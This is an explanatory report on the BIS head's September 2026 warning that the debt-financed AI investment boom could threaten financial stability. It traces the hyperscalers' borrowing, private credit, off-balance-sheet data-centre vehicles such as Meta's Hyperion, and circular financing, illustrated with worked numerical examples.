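# The BIS warning of September 2026 on the AI investment boom and financial stability

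## What the head of the BIS said in September 2026

Since the launch of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, companies have spent heavily on data centres, chips and cloud computing for artificial intelligence (AI). By 2026 this investment boom was large enough to raise the growth of whole economies, and central banks had begun to ask what would happen if it stopped. Pablo Hernández de Cos, General Manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), addressed this question in a speech in Mumbai on 10 September 2026. He saw a danger to financial stability, the financial system's ability to keep lending, making payments and absorbing losses during a shock. He also argued that AI makes economies harder for central banks to interpret.

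### The BIS and its General Manager

The BIS is a bank for central banks, which also own it. It was founded in 1930, and its first job was to oversee the payment of First World War reparations. It has 63 members, including the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the German Bundesbank, according to *Is the AI Boom Heading for a Dotcom-Style Bust?* on the news site Statement. The BIS describes its mission as supporting central banks' "pursuit of monetary and financial stability through international cooperation". It gives them a forum, publishes economic research, runs technology projects and provides financial services. It also houses the secretariats of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across countries, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks.

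The BIS has little power of its own. It does not set any country's interest rates, and it cannot require a technology company to borrow less or a fund to stop lending to one. The Basel Committee's standards take effect only when national authorities adopt them. The BIS's warnings matter mainly because central bankers hear them. In November 2024, its board was made up of 18 central bank governors and presidents, according to Central Banking's *Pablo Hernández de Cos to be next BIS general manager*.

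That month the BIS (2024) announced that its board had chosen Hernández de Cos to succeed Agustín Carstens for a five-year term, starting on 1 July 2025. According to his official biography, the BIS's *Pablo Hernández de Cos*, he joined the Bank of Spain in 1997, ran its economics and research department, and was its governor from 2018 to 2024, which gave him a seat on the ECB's Governing Council. He also chaired the Basel Committee from 2019 to 2024, so he has experience in bank regulation as well as monetary policy.

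### The speech, part by part

Hernández de Cos gave the speech *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability* (2026) at the Global Fintech Fest, a large gathering of the financial technology industry, at the invitation of the Reserve Bank of India and the organisers. He asked how AI is reshaping the global economy, how its effects differ between economies, and what this means for central banks. Most of the speech is about productivity, trade, jobs and the prospects of emerging economies. He discussed how the investment boom could end badly in three paragraphs near the end.

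He began with demand, where the effects are easiest to see. He said the five largest technology companies will spend over $1 trillion across 2025 and 2026 on AI-related capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Global AI investment is now around $500 billion and could reach between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030, according to a forecast he attributed to industry participants, who have a stake in it. Optimism about AI has also kept financial conditions easy and supported consumption through the wealth effect, the tendency of household spending to rise and fall with the value of what households own.

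In trade, prices of AI-related goods have risen sharply while other export prices have stayed flat or fallen. This helps Taiwan, Korea, Malaysia and Singapore, which sell these goods, and hurts countries that import the equipment for their data centres. But the exporters depend on very few companies. In Korea, for example, five firms earned about 43% of export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier.

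Hernández de Cos was hopeful about the supply side. Studies of individual tasks have found that generative AI raises productivity by between 10% and 65%, particularly in coding, consulting and professional writing. Nobody yet knows how much this will raise total factor productivity (TFP), the output per combined unit of labour and capital. Estimates vary widely, with a median of about half a percentage point of extra TFP growth a year. He said few workers have lost their jobs to AI so far, but nearly 80% of firms use their earnings calls to discuss plans to automate production and replace labour. Much of this comes from *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a BIS staff paper that he had commented on before its publication in July.

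The second part of the speech was about who stands to gain. BIS researchers studied 56 economies and 16 industries and found that sectors more exposed to AI grow faster in countries with better digital infrastructure, skills and regulation. Advanced economies should therefore benefit first. But he stressed that emerging economies differ enormously: China and several Middle Eastern countries are among the best prepared in the world, many poorer countries lag far behind, and India is in between, with "a genuine opportunity" to catch up.

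He then turned from the use of AI to its production. The supply chain has five layers (chips, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications), and across most of it high fixed costs and economies of scale favour a few giant firms. He raised this as a problem for countries deciding where to specialise. Although he did not make the connection, it is also relevant to the stability argument, because companies have more reason to race each other in a market with room for only a few winners.

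In the third part, he said that AI does not change the objectives of monetary policy but makes the economy harder to read, because it affects demand, supply and financial markets at the same time. Central banks rely on several quantities that nobody can observe directly. Potential output is the most an economy can produce without pushing inflation up, and the output gap is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential. The natural rate of interest, or r-star, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains an economy running at potential. Economists already estimate these with wide margins of error, and AI could widen those margins. He sketched three long-run scenarios, in which growth either settles at a higher rate, explodes or eventually stalls for lack of consumer demand.

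The first stability concern he raised was cyber security. New AI models help both attackers and defenders, but they may help attackers more, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness while a defender has to protect the whole system. Other central bankers had said similar things over the summer. In *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described how agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, is transforming cyber risk in finance. Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had told the G20 group of large economies that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". The cyber risk grows as AI improves, whereas the investment risk comes from AI earning less than its backers expect.

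### The financial stability argument

His argument about the boom involves several kinds of company. Hyperscalers are the few very large companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, that own and rent out cloud computing worldwide. AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build the leading models. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, which they often buy with borrowed money.

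Some of the lenders are banks, but many are funds, insurers, pension schemes and other non-bank financial firms. Private credit means loans that these non-banks negotiate directly with a borrower and that do not trade publicly. Sometimes the borrower is a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns a single project and borrows against it, often to keep the debt off the sponsoring firm's balance sheet.

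Hernández de Cos did not number his steps, and he started from share prices, but the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Debt replaces earnings. The capex of the largest firms is outpacing their cash flows, so they rely more on borrowing and increasingly on private credit.
2. The financing is opaque. His example was circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that commits to buying the supplier's products. Chipmakers and hyperscalers take stakes in AI firms, which promise to buy their chips and computing power, and outsiders struggle to see or value the links.
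3. Competition drives over-investment. AI firms are in an "investment arms race" and may commit too many resources to it.
4. Returns may disappoint. Share prices are high, depend heavily on a few companies, and assume ambitious future earnings.
5. Investment falls. If the returns do disappoint, firms pull back and the capex boom turns into a bust.
6. The damage spreads. Share prices drop, households cut their spending, and the effects reach other countries.

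The claims about borrowing, opacity and an arms race concern the present, so existing data can help test them. The claims about disappointing returns and what would follow are conditional. Hernández de Cos gave no probability, date or estimate of losses for them, and the only numbers in this part of the speech are the decades of earlier booms. He relied heavily on those precedents instead, citing the rush to build canals in the 1830s, Britain's railway boom a decade later, electrification in the 1920s and the dotcom years at the end of the 1990s. He said all four rested on important technological breakthroughs and drew in more capital than the eventual returns could justify.

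In his account, the arms race makes a bust more likely, but the damage could exceed that of past episodes for two other reasons. Households now hold more wealth in shares, so they might cut consumption more sharply if prices fell. US stocks also account for so much of the world's equity markets that losses could spread globally. He added that windfall gains from AI-related sales may feed domestic asset bubbles in some exporting countries.

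Hernández de Cos began his Mumbai argument with debt but gave it no explicit role in how the damage would spread. He had been clearer in June, when he made an earlier version of the same case at the BIS's annual meeting. In *Strengthening foundations for the future* (2026), he said that if capex slowed, borrowers across the supply chain might struggle to replace the lost revenue and service their debts. He also named higher interest rates as a second possible trigger, which could cause a sudden repricing of credit risk even without any disappointment over AI. He made neither point in Mumbai.

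He ended the passage in Mumbai by qualifying it: "I do not say that this is where the AI boom must lead." He used mild language for a warning about financial stability, saying that the scale and speed of the investment, and the size of the commercial returns people expect from it, "do warrant some caution".

### How the press reported it

Reuters' *AI boom poses new financial stability risks, BIS head says* is a fair summary for its length and quotes the qualification in full. It leaves out much of the reasoning, including the arms race, households' larger shareholdings, the global weight of US stocks and the cyber concern. It reports that valuations are high and financing is opaque, but doesn't explain why firms might over-invest or why a correction could hurt more than earlier ones did.

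Hernández de Cos called much of the financing opaque and interconnected, but the phrase "merited close scrutiny" and the description of the risks as "new" also come from Reuters. In June he had listed financial vulnerabilities, including stretched share prices and the AI sector's growing debt, among the pressures that were not new but had grown.

Headlines about the BIS's other work that summer differed more from the texts they covered. American Banker published Crosman's *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns* (2026) after the BIS released its Annual Economic Report in June. In the report, the lesson of past booms was "potential downside risks in the near term", a phrase quoted in Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026). Crosman's headline had some basis, though, because the report also noted that earlier booms had ended in "economy-wide recessions". A fortnight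 later, PYMNTS ran the headline *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*, which attributed a study by one BIS economist, Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, to the whole institution.

### BIS statements on AI investment, January to October 2026

The Mumbai speech is part of a series whose items do not carry equal authority. The Annual Economic Report is the BIS's flagship publication. Staff write the bulletins and the short boxes in the BIS's Quarterly Review, with a notice that the views are their own. Not all of the research is gloomy. EconoTimes' *Julius Baer CEO Says AI Bubble Poses Greater Risk Than Banking Crisis* describes a BIS bulletin on how bond markets react to news about AI financing. On days with such news, the term premium on ten-year US government bonds, the extra return investors want for holding long-term debt, rose slightly and then fell back within two trading days.

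The list below gives the main statements in order, along with two October appearances by Hernández de Cos on related subjects.

- 7 January: BIS economists expect AI firms to move from operating cash flows to debt, and judge the risks to the economy and financial stability moderate.
- Around the start of March: in an update that the news service Mondo Visione carried, the BIS describes AI giants that operate in several layers of the supply chain.
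- 16 March: the authors of a BIS Quarterly Review box explain how private credit for AI infrastructure ties hyperscalers more closely to non-bank investors.
- 28 June: the Annual Economic Report raises the possibility of "a protracted investment bust", and Hernández de Cos presents it in Basel.
- 14 July: Rungcharoenkitkul publishes his study of the investment contest, in which "the larger the boom, the deeper the eventual bust".
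- 28 July: Aldasoro and colleagues list over-investment, misallocated resources and weaker credit quality among the risks of excessive optimism.
- 10 September: Hernández de Cos speaks in Mumbai.
- Mid-September: the BIS assesses the rally in AI-linked shares in its Quarterly Review.
- 5 October: in Vienna he gives a lecture, *The role of central banks in managing financial crises* (2026).
- 7 October: an interview with him appears, Hinge's *BIS's Hernández de Cos on AI, non-bank risk and tokenisation* (2026).
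- 27 October: Eren (2026), in *Building AI on credit*, reports that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements pay for a rising share of AI capex.

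## How AI investment moved from earnings to debt

Hernández de Cos begins his argument with a change in how the largest technology firms pay for data centres and chips. For years they used cash from their businesses. In 2026 most of the hyperscalers spent more than that cash and borrowed much of the difference.

A company normally pays for investment first from its operating cash flow, the cash it receives from customers minus the cash cost of running the business. If that isn't enough, it can use cash saved in earlier years, and after that it has to raise money from outside. It can sell bonds, which are tradable promises to repay a sum with interest, borrow from banks, or negotiate a loan with a private credit fund. It can also raise money by selling new shares. It never has to repay that money, but the existing owners end up with a smaller part of the company.

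### What happens when capex grows faster than cash flow

Suppose a company has an operating cash flow of 100, spends 120 on capex and pays 20 to its shareholders. It needs 140 and has 100, so if it has no reserves it must borrow 40.

Now suppose its cash flow grows by 10% a year and its capex by 25%, while payouts stay at 20. Each year it also pays 5% interest on the debt it had at the end of the previous year.

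| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow, before interest | 100 | 110 | 121 |
| Capex | 120 | 150 | 187.5 |
| Payouts to shareholders | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Interest | 0 | 2 | 5.1 |
| New borrowing | 40 | 62 | 91.6 |
| Debt at the end of the year | 40 | 102 | 193.6 |

Debt increases almost fivefold between the first year and the third, although the business is growing at a healthy rate. About 70% of the increase comes from the gap between capex and cash flow, which widens every year. Most of the rest comes from payouts to shareholders, and very little comes from interest.

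Whether the debt is a problem depends on the company's later investment and cash flow. If it stopped investing after the third year and its cash flow held at 121, it could repay everything in a little over two years, but repayment would take nearly six years if its cash flow halved.

### Capex and cash flow at the largest firms

Forecasts for the rest of the decade are well above the $1 trillion or more that Hernández de Cos cited for the five largest firms in 2025 and 2026. The OECD's *Corporate debt market outlook in a transforming world* reports projected capex of $4.1 trillion between 2026 and 2030 for nine companies, most of them American. For comparison, all non-financial companies in the United States spent just over $3 trillion on capex in 2025.

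*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a BIS bulletin from January 2026, describes the finances of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle just before their own cash ran short. These five had historically carried much less debt relative to their assets than other US companies. But their capex was rising quickly, both in dollars and as a share of revenue, and had overtaken their free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex).

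That last finding does not by itself mean that firms need outside funding. A firm with an operating cash flow of 100 and capex of 60 has a free cash flow of 40, which is less than its capex, yet it pays for all of its investment itself. Capex exceeds operating cash flow only when free cash flow is negative.

For most hyperscalers this happened in 2026, according to ECB findings that Colliander (2026) reported in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* for the Swedish site Realtid. Moltzen (2026) calculated in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* that Amazon spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment in the quarter to September, against an operating cash flow of $42.4 billion. That is about 182 of capex for every 100 of cash flow, far above the 120 in the example. Alphabet reported a free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion, and Oracle had capex of $28.5 billion against an operating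 cash flow of $23.1 billion.

Earnings still pay for a large part of the boom. Amazon's cash flow was about 55% of its capex in that quarter, and Oracle's was about 81%. Both firms have added debt, but earnings remain their larger source of money.

### How much AI companies have borrowed

Companies worldwide issued $599 billion of AI-related debt between January and late November 2026, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025. The figures come from the Chinese financial site 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). June was the busiest month, with $115 billion, followed by November, with $80 billion before the month had ended. Most of the borrowers were investment-grade, meaning that rating agencies consider them unlikely to default. Issuers of riskier high-yield bonds came next, followed by borrowers using leveraged loans and private debt.

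The US Federal Reserve's separate measure of AI-related debt passed $680 billion by October, about five times the total for 2023. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), it includes both public deals and securities that companies sell only to large institutions under US Rule 144A. It excludes a more private kind of placement, so even this higher figure leaves out some of the borrowing that outsiders find hardest to see.

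Hyperscalers and data centre developers alone had issued almost $368 billion of bonds by late October, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026). They accounted for about a third of the year's growth in global bond issuance, and Amazon became the world's fourth-largest bond issuer.

| What the figure counts | Amount | Period | Reported by |
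|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related debt worldwide, including loans and private debt | $599bn | 2026 to late November | 金融界 |
| Federal Reserve measure of AI-related debt | over $680bn | by October 2026 | EconoTimes, Moltzen |
| Bonds from hyperscalers and data centre developers | almost $368bn | 2026 to late October | 金融界 |
| Hyperscalers' bonds in the US market | over $200bn | 2026 to mid-November | Colliander |

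These totals overlap, so adding them would count the same bonds several times. They are also all gross figures, so a bond issued to repay an old one raises the total without adding to the company's debt.

The firms are using nearly every available source of money. Alphabet's finance chief said in a statement carried by Euronext that the company has accumulated $100 billion of debt in six major currencies. Rijo (2026) reported in *AI's debt bill* that Meta has sold bonds due in 2065 and Alphabet has sold a 100-year note.

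In early November, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle disclosed plans to raise more than $131 billion through loans and new shares, according to *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026) on the Russian site ServerNews. The largest item was an $80 billion credit line for Amazon, which adds to debt only when the company draws on it. The share sales are surprising because Aldasoro and colleagues thought in the BIS bulletin that new equity might be too slow and costly to be of much use.

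If the nine companies in the OECD's projection financed half their capex with bonds, they would borrow an average of about $410 billion a year. The OECD puts that at 15% of what issuers worldwide have historically raised in a year. The French bank BNP Paribas expects AI borrowing to end the long period of cheap corporate credit, according to TNW's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*. BNP also lends to the industry, and was one of seven banks that provided $830 million to the French AI lab Mistral in March.

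### Private credit and the BIS's judgement in January

Private credit supplies less of this borrowing than bonds do, but it has grown from almost nothing. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that private credit funds had over $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related companies, almost 8% of all private credit, up from less than 1%. They expected the total to reach $300–600 billion by 2030, extrapolating from forecasts of AI investment.

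They said private credit was appealing because a private lender can write a contract around risks that banks and bond investors may not want, complete the deal quickly and renegotiate it later if something goes wrong. For data centres, those risks include construction delays, electricity shortages and dependence on one or two tenants.

AI companies took larger loans than companies in other sectors, averaging $169 million against $90 million, but on very similar terms. Lenders secured 46% of AI loans with collateral and 48% of other loans. AI loans ran for an average of 4.7 years and other loans for 4.8. The spread, which is the interest a borrower pays above a benchmark rate, was 6.2 percentage points for AI companies and 6.1 for the rest.

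These spreads suggest that private lenders consider AI companies about as risky as any other borrower. The result held after accounting for differences in loan terms, location and company age. Shareholders, meanwhile, pay prices that assume exceptional future profits. According to the paper, share prices had "run far ahead of debt market pricing", which means that either the lenders underestimate the risks or the shareholders overestimate the cash that AI will generate.

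The gap is a useful warning sign, but it's weaker evidence of a mistake than they suggest. A lender gets back at most its principal and interest, while shareholders keep whatever is left. A company with a modest chance of enormous profits could therefore be an ordinary credit risk and still deserve a high share price. The comparison may also mix different kinds of company, because the loan data cover firms that the data provider PitchBook classifies under artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology, a much wider group than the few giants that dominate the stock market.

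Overall, according to the bulletin, risks to the economy and to financial stability "appear moderate", partly because the sums involved were relatively small. By mid-2025, US spending on data centres and on factories for chips and other IT hardware was about 1% of GDP. The rise in investment was similar to that of the US shale oil boom of the 2010s and half as large as the increase in IT investment during the dotcom years. Lenders' exposure was also small. About a fifth of private credit funds had lent to AI-related firms, and such loans made up only around 5% of the average fund's lending.

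Spending on data centres and those factories had added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to US growth since 2022, although some of the equipment was imported, so the net effect was smaller. Total IT investment, a much broader category that includes software, accounted for almost half of recent growth. The paper warned that a collapse could weigh on the economy, that some financing structures might hide debt, and that losses could be larger than history suggests if share prices fell at the same time.

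That verdict rests mostly on data from 2025. Since then, annual issuance of AI debt has more than doubled, and most hyperscalers have gone from positive to negative free cash flow. In May the ECB also warned that insurers and pension funds could lose money if private credit to AI kept growing rapidly and the technology disappointed (FT中文网, *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*).

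### The ECB's findings on AI debt and euro bonds

The ECB returned to the subject in November with two boxes, or short studies, in its twice-yearly review of financial stability. *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026) covers AI debt in general. *Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market* (Vaz Cruz, 2026) covers the bonds that US technology firms sell in euros.

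The ECB's tone was more pessimistic than that of the January bulletin. It saw "historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles" in the rapid move to debt, a phrase that Lichtenberg (2026) used in the headline of a report for Fortune. According to Colliander, though, the ECB did not call AI a bubble. The ECB estimated that the technology giants had over $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at the end of June, far more than the debts on their balance sheets.

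It also found that the firms' debts last longer than the useful life of much of what they buy, especially advanced chips. This is at odds with the BIS bulletin, which described debt as a good match for the "long economic life" of data centres. The bulletin also cites a common rule of thumb that the building accounts for a quarter of the cost of a new data centre and the equipment inside it for the rest, which helps to explain the difference. A 40-year bond may suit the building, but the borrower will still owe money on the first chips when it has to pay for their replacements.

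European investors have become a significant source of funds for hyperscalers. In *Big tech, big debt*, an ECB staff analysis from August, Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues (2026) counted around €40 billion of hyperscalers' euro bonds, only slightly more than 1% of the main indices of euro corporate bonds. But hyperscalers borrow for unusually long periods, and by November they accounted for almost 8% of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years left to run. Long bonds suit pension funds and insurers, which must make payments decades from now. In Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI*, Carlo De Luca of Gamma Capital Markets said that part of Europe's pension and insurance savings "ends up financing US cloud and AI infrastructure".

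These investors have begun to demand higher returns. Duquerroy and colleagues found that demand for new hyperscaler bonds weakened after mid-2026, and that spreads widened when the firms announced more capex or more borrowing. Spreads on other companies' bonds stayed stable. By November, hyperscalers were paying more to borrow than other companies with the same credit rating, particularly on long-term bonds. The ECB thought this might mean that investors find the agencies' ratings too generous. The higher borrowing costs also suggest that the gap between optimistic shareholders and relaxed lenders had started to close, at least in the bond market.

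A heavy supply of these bonds could make borrowing more expensive for others. Investors with limited room in their portfolios may sell other bonds to buy hyperscalers' debt, and funds that track an index must buy more of it as its weight in the index grows. In a letter to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November, ECB president Lagarde (2026) wrote that euro area investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly, with only small and temporary effects on similar companies and no significant effect on government bond yields. But she expected AI-related borrowing to grow substantially and to involve many more kinds of company.

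### Why debt changes the risk

If a company pays for a data centre out of its earnings and the data centre fails, the losses can be limited to its shareholders. If the company borrowed the money, it still owes the interest and principal. It can cut dividends in a bad year, but it defaults if it misses an interest payment.

Many of these payments can also rise. The private credit loans in the BIS bulletin charge a spread over a benchmark that moves with central bank rates, so each extra percentage point adds about $1.7 million a year to the interest on the average AI loan of $169 million. Fixed-rate bonds protect the borrower from such increases until they fall due. Central banks were raising rates in the autumn of 2026 to contain inflation from higher energy prices, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). In its June coverage of the BIS's annual report, Fortune (2026)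 had described the danger that the rate rises needed to control inflation could cause a debt-financed AI boom to collapse.

A debt's due date matters because companies often repay old debt with new debt. Alphabet won't have to refinance its 100-year note this century. A company that took a private credit loan of average length in 2025 will have to repay or replace it around 2030, whatever the state of the market. Long debt worsens the mismatch with short-lived chips, but it protects a company from having to borrow at a bad time.

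Lenders can also refuse the next loan. With private credit funds, this is a greater danger than a sudden run like a bank's, because most of them lock in their investors' money for years. In the worked example, the company needed to borrow 91.6 in the third year to pay for capex of 187.5. Without that loan, and without cutting payouts, it would have had to reduce capex to about 96, roughly half the planned amount. A company in this position can be forced to stop building even if its customers are satisfied and its business is growing. For this reason, *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) argued that credit may determine the pace of AI's expansion. Brill runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, so he is one of the people who decide whether to lend.

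### Which borrowers can carry the debt

The largest firms started with little debt and earn a lot, which is the best reply to these worries. The hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) have risen by $323 billion, according to *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026), on the Chinese site 中财网. At an interest rate of 5%, the extra debt would cost about $18 billion a year, a small fraction of the extra earnings. On these numbers, a wave of hyperscaler defaults looks very unlikely in the near future, and the firms don't closely resemble the households with weak credit that took out subprime mortgages.

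However, EBITDA makes the firms' finances look stronger than they are because it leaves out depreciation, the cost of assets wearing out. This is a large and recurring expense for a company that buys chips every few years. The figures also exclude much of what the firms owe through leases and special purpose vehicles. According to the same summary, free cash flow is expected to worsen before it improves, reaching minus $200 billion in 2027. The recovery depends on EBITDA growing by 30% a year until 2029, which requires AI revenue that the firms have yet to earn.

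The reply also relies on averages, which can hide large differences between companies. Oracle is one of the five companies in the BIS bulletin, but investors already demand noticeably higher returns to hold its debt. 中财网 used it as the main example of growing caution among investors, who now look more closely at whether projects are finished on time, what the leases guarantee and what collateral backs a loan.

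Unlike the five hyperscalers, neoclouds, data centre developers and AI labs don't have decades of profits from advertising or software to fall back on. Some take short-term loans and expect to replace them with longer-term financing later, as Core Scientific, a data centre company, did recently with a $1.125 billion bridge loan. The companies that use high-yield bonds, leveraged loans and private credit owe less in total than the hyperscalers, but they pay more to borrow and usually have to refinance sooner.

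The hyperscalers' financial strength may not help these borrowers much in a downturn, when a hyperscaler can protect its own cash by postponing its next data centre or declining to renew a lease. If a developer with one large tenant and a loan due in 2030 loses that lease, it also loses the income it planned to use to repay the loan.

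## Off-balance-sheet and circular financing

A hyperscaler's reported debt leaves out many of the payments it has promised to make. It can rent a data centre from a separate company that borrowed to build it, and that company's loans don't appear in the hyperscaler's accounts. Hernández de Cos gave circular deals as his example of opaque financing. In these deals, chipmakers and cloud companies invest in the AI labs that buy from them, so some of the investors' sales depend on money they supplied themselves.

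### How a data centre vehicle works

A hyperscaler can borrow the money for a data centre and build it alone. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a BIS staff box from March 2026, describes a common alternative, in which the hyperscaler and a group of investors set up a special purpose vehicle or joint venture to own the project.

Suppose the vehicle needs 100. Its owners put in the first 20, with 16 coming from investment funds and other outside sponsors and 4 from the hyperscaler, which typically takes a minority stake. The vehicle borrows the remaining 80 through a private placement, a sale of debt directly to a small number of large investors, including private credit funds and insurers. Banks support the vehicle with funding lines.

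When the data centre is ready, the hyperscaler rents it for 10 a year and pays the running costs. If the loan carries 6% interest, the first year's rent covers 4.8 of interest and 3 of repayments, and leaves 2.2 for the owners. The hyperscaler has replaced one large payment at the start with smaller ones over many years. In some deals it signs a capacity contract instead of a lease, committing to buy or reserve a set amount of electricity and computing power.

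An exit clause lets the tenant leave before the vehicle has repaid its debt. If this vehicle repays 3 a year, it needs almost 27 years to repay its debt of 80. If the tenant has committed to only five years, the lenders are relying on it to renew several times.

A hyperscaler that leases a data centre from a financing vehicle may offer a guarantee to reassure the vehicle's lenders. One form is a residual value guarantee, in which the hyperscaler agrees to pay some or all of the shortfall if the data centre is worth less than a set amount when the hyperscaler leaves. Because the hyperscaler has a strong credit rating, the guarantee can give the vehicle's debt some features of an investment-grade bond, even though the vehicle has only one source of income.

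Bankers told Insurance Journal (2026) that such vehicles and joint ventures are becoming the usual choice for AI data centres. Some vehicles own property and others own short-lived chips, which are riskier collateral. In another version, an outside contractor develops the data centre and the hyperscaler rents it without owning any of it. According to Fortune, the BIS's annual report noted that these long leases also contain exit clauses.

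### What appears on whose balance sheet

The vehicle's balance sheet shows a data centre that cost 100 and a debt of 80. If the hyperscaler doesn't control the vehicle, its balance sheet shows its investment of 4 but not the debt of 80. Under US accounting rules, a company generally has to include a vehicle in its accounts if it directs the vehicle's most important activities and has a significant share of the gains or losses. A hyperscaler with a minority stake can often avoid including the vehicle.

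Once a lease begins, US rules require the tenant to record a liability on its balance sheet for the rent it has committed to pay. Five years of rent at 10 a year, discounted at 6%, comes to about 42, which is little more than half of the vehicle's debt. Later renewals count only if the tenant is reasonably certain to choose them. Before the lease begins, which can mean throughout construction, the commitment appears only in the notes to the accounts.

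At the end of 2025, the five largest US hyperscalers had agreed to pay $969 billion in future data centre rent, according to a count by the rating agency Moody's cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). About 68% of it, or $662 billion, was for leases that had not yet begun, so it appeared in those notes but not on the balance sheets.

The Bank of England included more kinds of obligation in its November estimate. It put the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly over $4 trillion, counting debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The ECB's figure for June was also over $4 trillion, but it counted only off-balance-sheet commitments, so the two estimates support each other less than the similar totals suggest.

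They are also poor guides to possible losses. A company that honours a purchase commitment gets chips or electricity for its money, and a guarantee costs nothing unless the event it covers happens.

### Who loses if the tenant leaves

Suppose the hyperscaler in the example leaves after five years because demand for AI has disappointed. The vehicle has repaid 15 and still owes 65. Other companies need fewer data centres too, so this one is now worth only 40. The table compares a lease without a guarantee to one in which the tenant guaranteed a value of at least 60 but capped its payment at 15. It leaves out profits the owners have already received.

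| Loss | No guarantee | Guarantee capped at 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside owners | 16 | 16 |
| Hyperscaler | 4 | 19 |
| Lenders | 25 | 10 |
| Total | 45 | 45 |

If the hyperscaler had built the data centre itself, it would have borne the whole loss of 45. The vehicle therefore transfers a real risk to other investors, who receive interest and profits for accepting it.

The March box calls these arrangements "shadow borrowing" because the obligations are economically similar to debt. The term fits best when the tenant has signed a long lease or given a large guarantee. A hyperscaler with a short lease and no guarantee owes much less than an ordinary borrower would, so the lenders bear most of the risk. That may be worse for financial stability, because a hyperscaler can draw on its other businesses to absorb a loss, whereas the vehicle has only its data centre. This is one reason to take seriously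 the call in the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) to strengthen financial stability "beyond the banking perimeter".

The example also shows why lenders should treat a tenant's departure and a fall in property values as linked risks. A hyperscaler is most likely to leave when computing capacity is plentiful, which is also when a replacement tenant will be hardest to find. It may leave several data centres at once and have to pay on several guarantees in the same year. The BIS box lists such payments as one way for a shock to spread, along with vehicles that struggle to refinance and private credit funds that lend less in bad times.

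### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Meta used this structure for Hyperion, a data centre campus in Louisiana. In October 2025, it put the development cost at about $27 billion. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of the joint venture and Meta kept 20%. The funds paid in about $7 billion in cash, while Meta contributed land and unfinished construction work and received a one-off payment of about $3 billion. Part of the funds' money was to come from a private sale of debt to the asset manager PIMCO and other bond investors.

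Meta agreed to rent the whole campus under leases with an initial term of four years and options to extend. It also gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves during that period and certain conditions are met, it must make a capped payment based on the campus's value at the time.

The short leases give Meta flexibility, as the company said, but its guarantee lasts four times as long as the first four-year lease term, so the rent for those four years understates what Meta might have to pay. The $27 billion covers buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections. It excludes the chips, so the venture's investors don't depend on the resale value of hardware that may be obsolete in a few years.

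### Poor disclosure and repeated pledging

Meta published the main terms of Hyperion, but many borrowers are much smaller or don't publish accounts. In its annual report, the BIS called the terms of circular deals and data centre leases "typically poorly disclosed" and warned of "the same asset being pledged multiple times", according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026).

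Pledging an asset means promising it to a lender in case the borrower doesn't repay. Several lenders can legitimately depend on one asset. Suppose a vehicle owns chips worth 100 and pledges them to borrow 70 from a private credit fund. The vehicle's owner borrows 20 against its stake, which is worth the other 30. The fund then borrows 40 from a bank, pledging the loan it made to the vehicle. The three loans total 130, but the only physical asset behind them is worth 100.

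If the value of the chips falls to 50 and the vehicle defaults, the fund recovers 50 of its 70 and repays the bank its 40. The lender to the vehicle's owner loses all 20, and the owner loses the remaining 10. Total losses are 50, the same as the fall in the value of the chips. The extra borrowing does not add to the losses here, but it spreads them to lenders who may not have realised how much they depended on the price of chips.

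Lenders face a more serious problem if a borrower pledges the same chips to two funds, each of which thinks it has the first claim. If each fund lends 70 against chips worth 100, the loans exceed the value of the collateral by 40, even if chip prices never fall. Lenders can guard against this by checking registers of existing claims and identifying individual chips. The risk is greater when chips move between sites or several related companies borrow against the same project.

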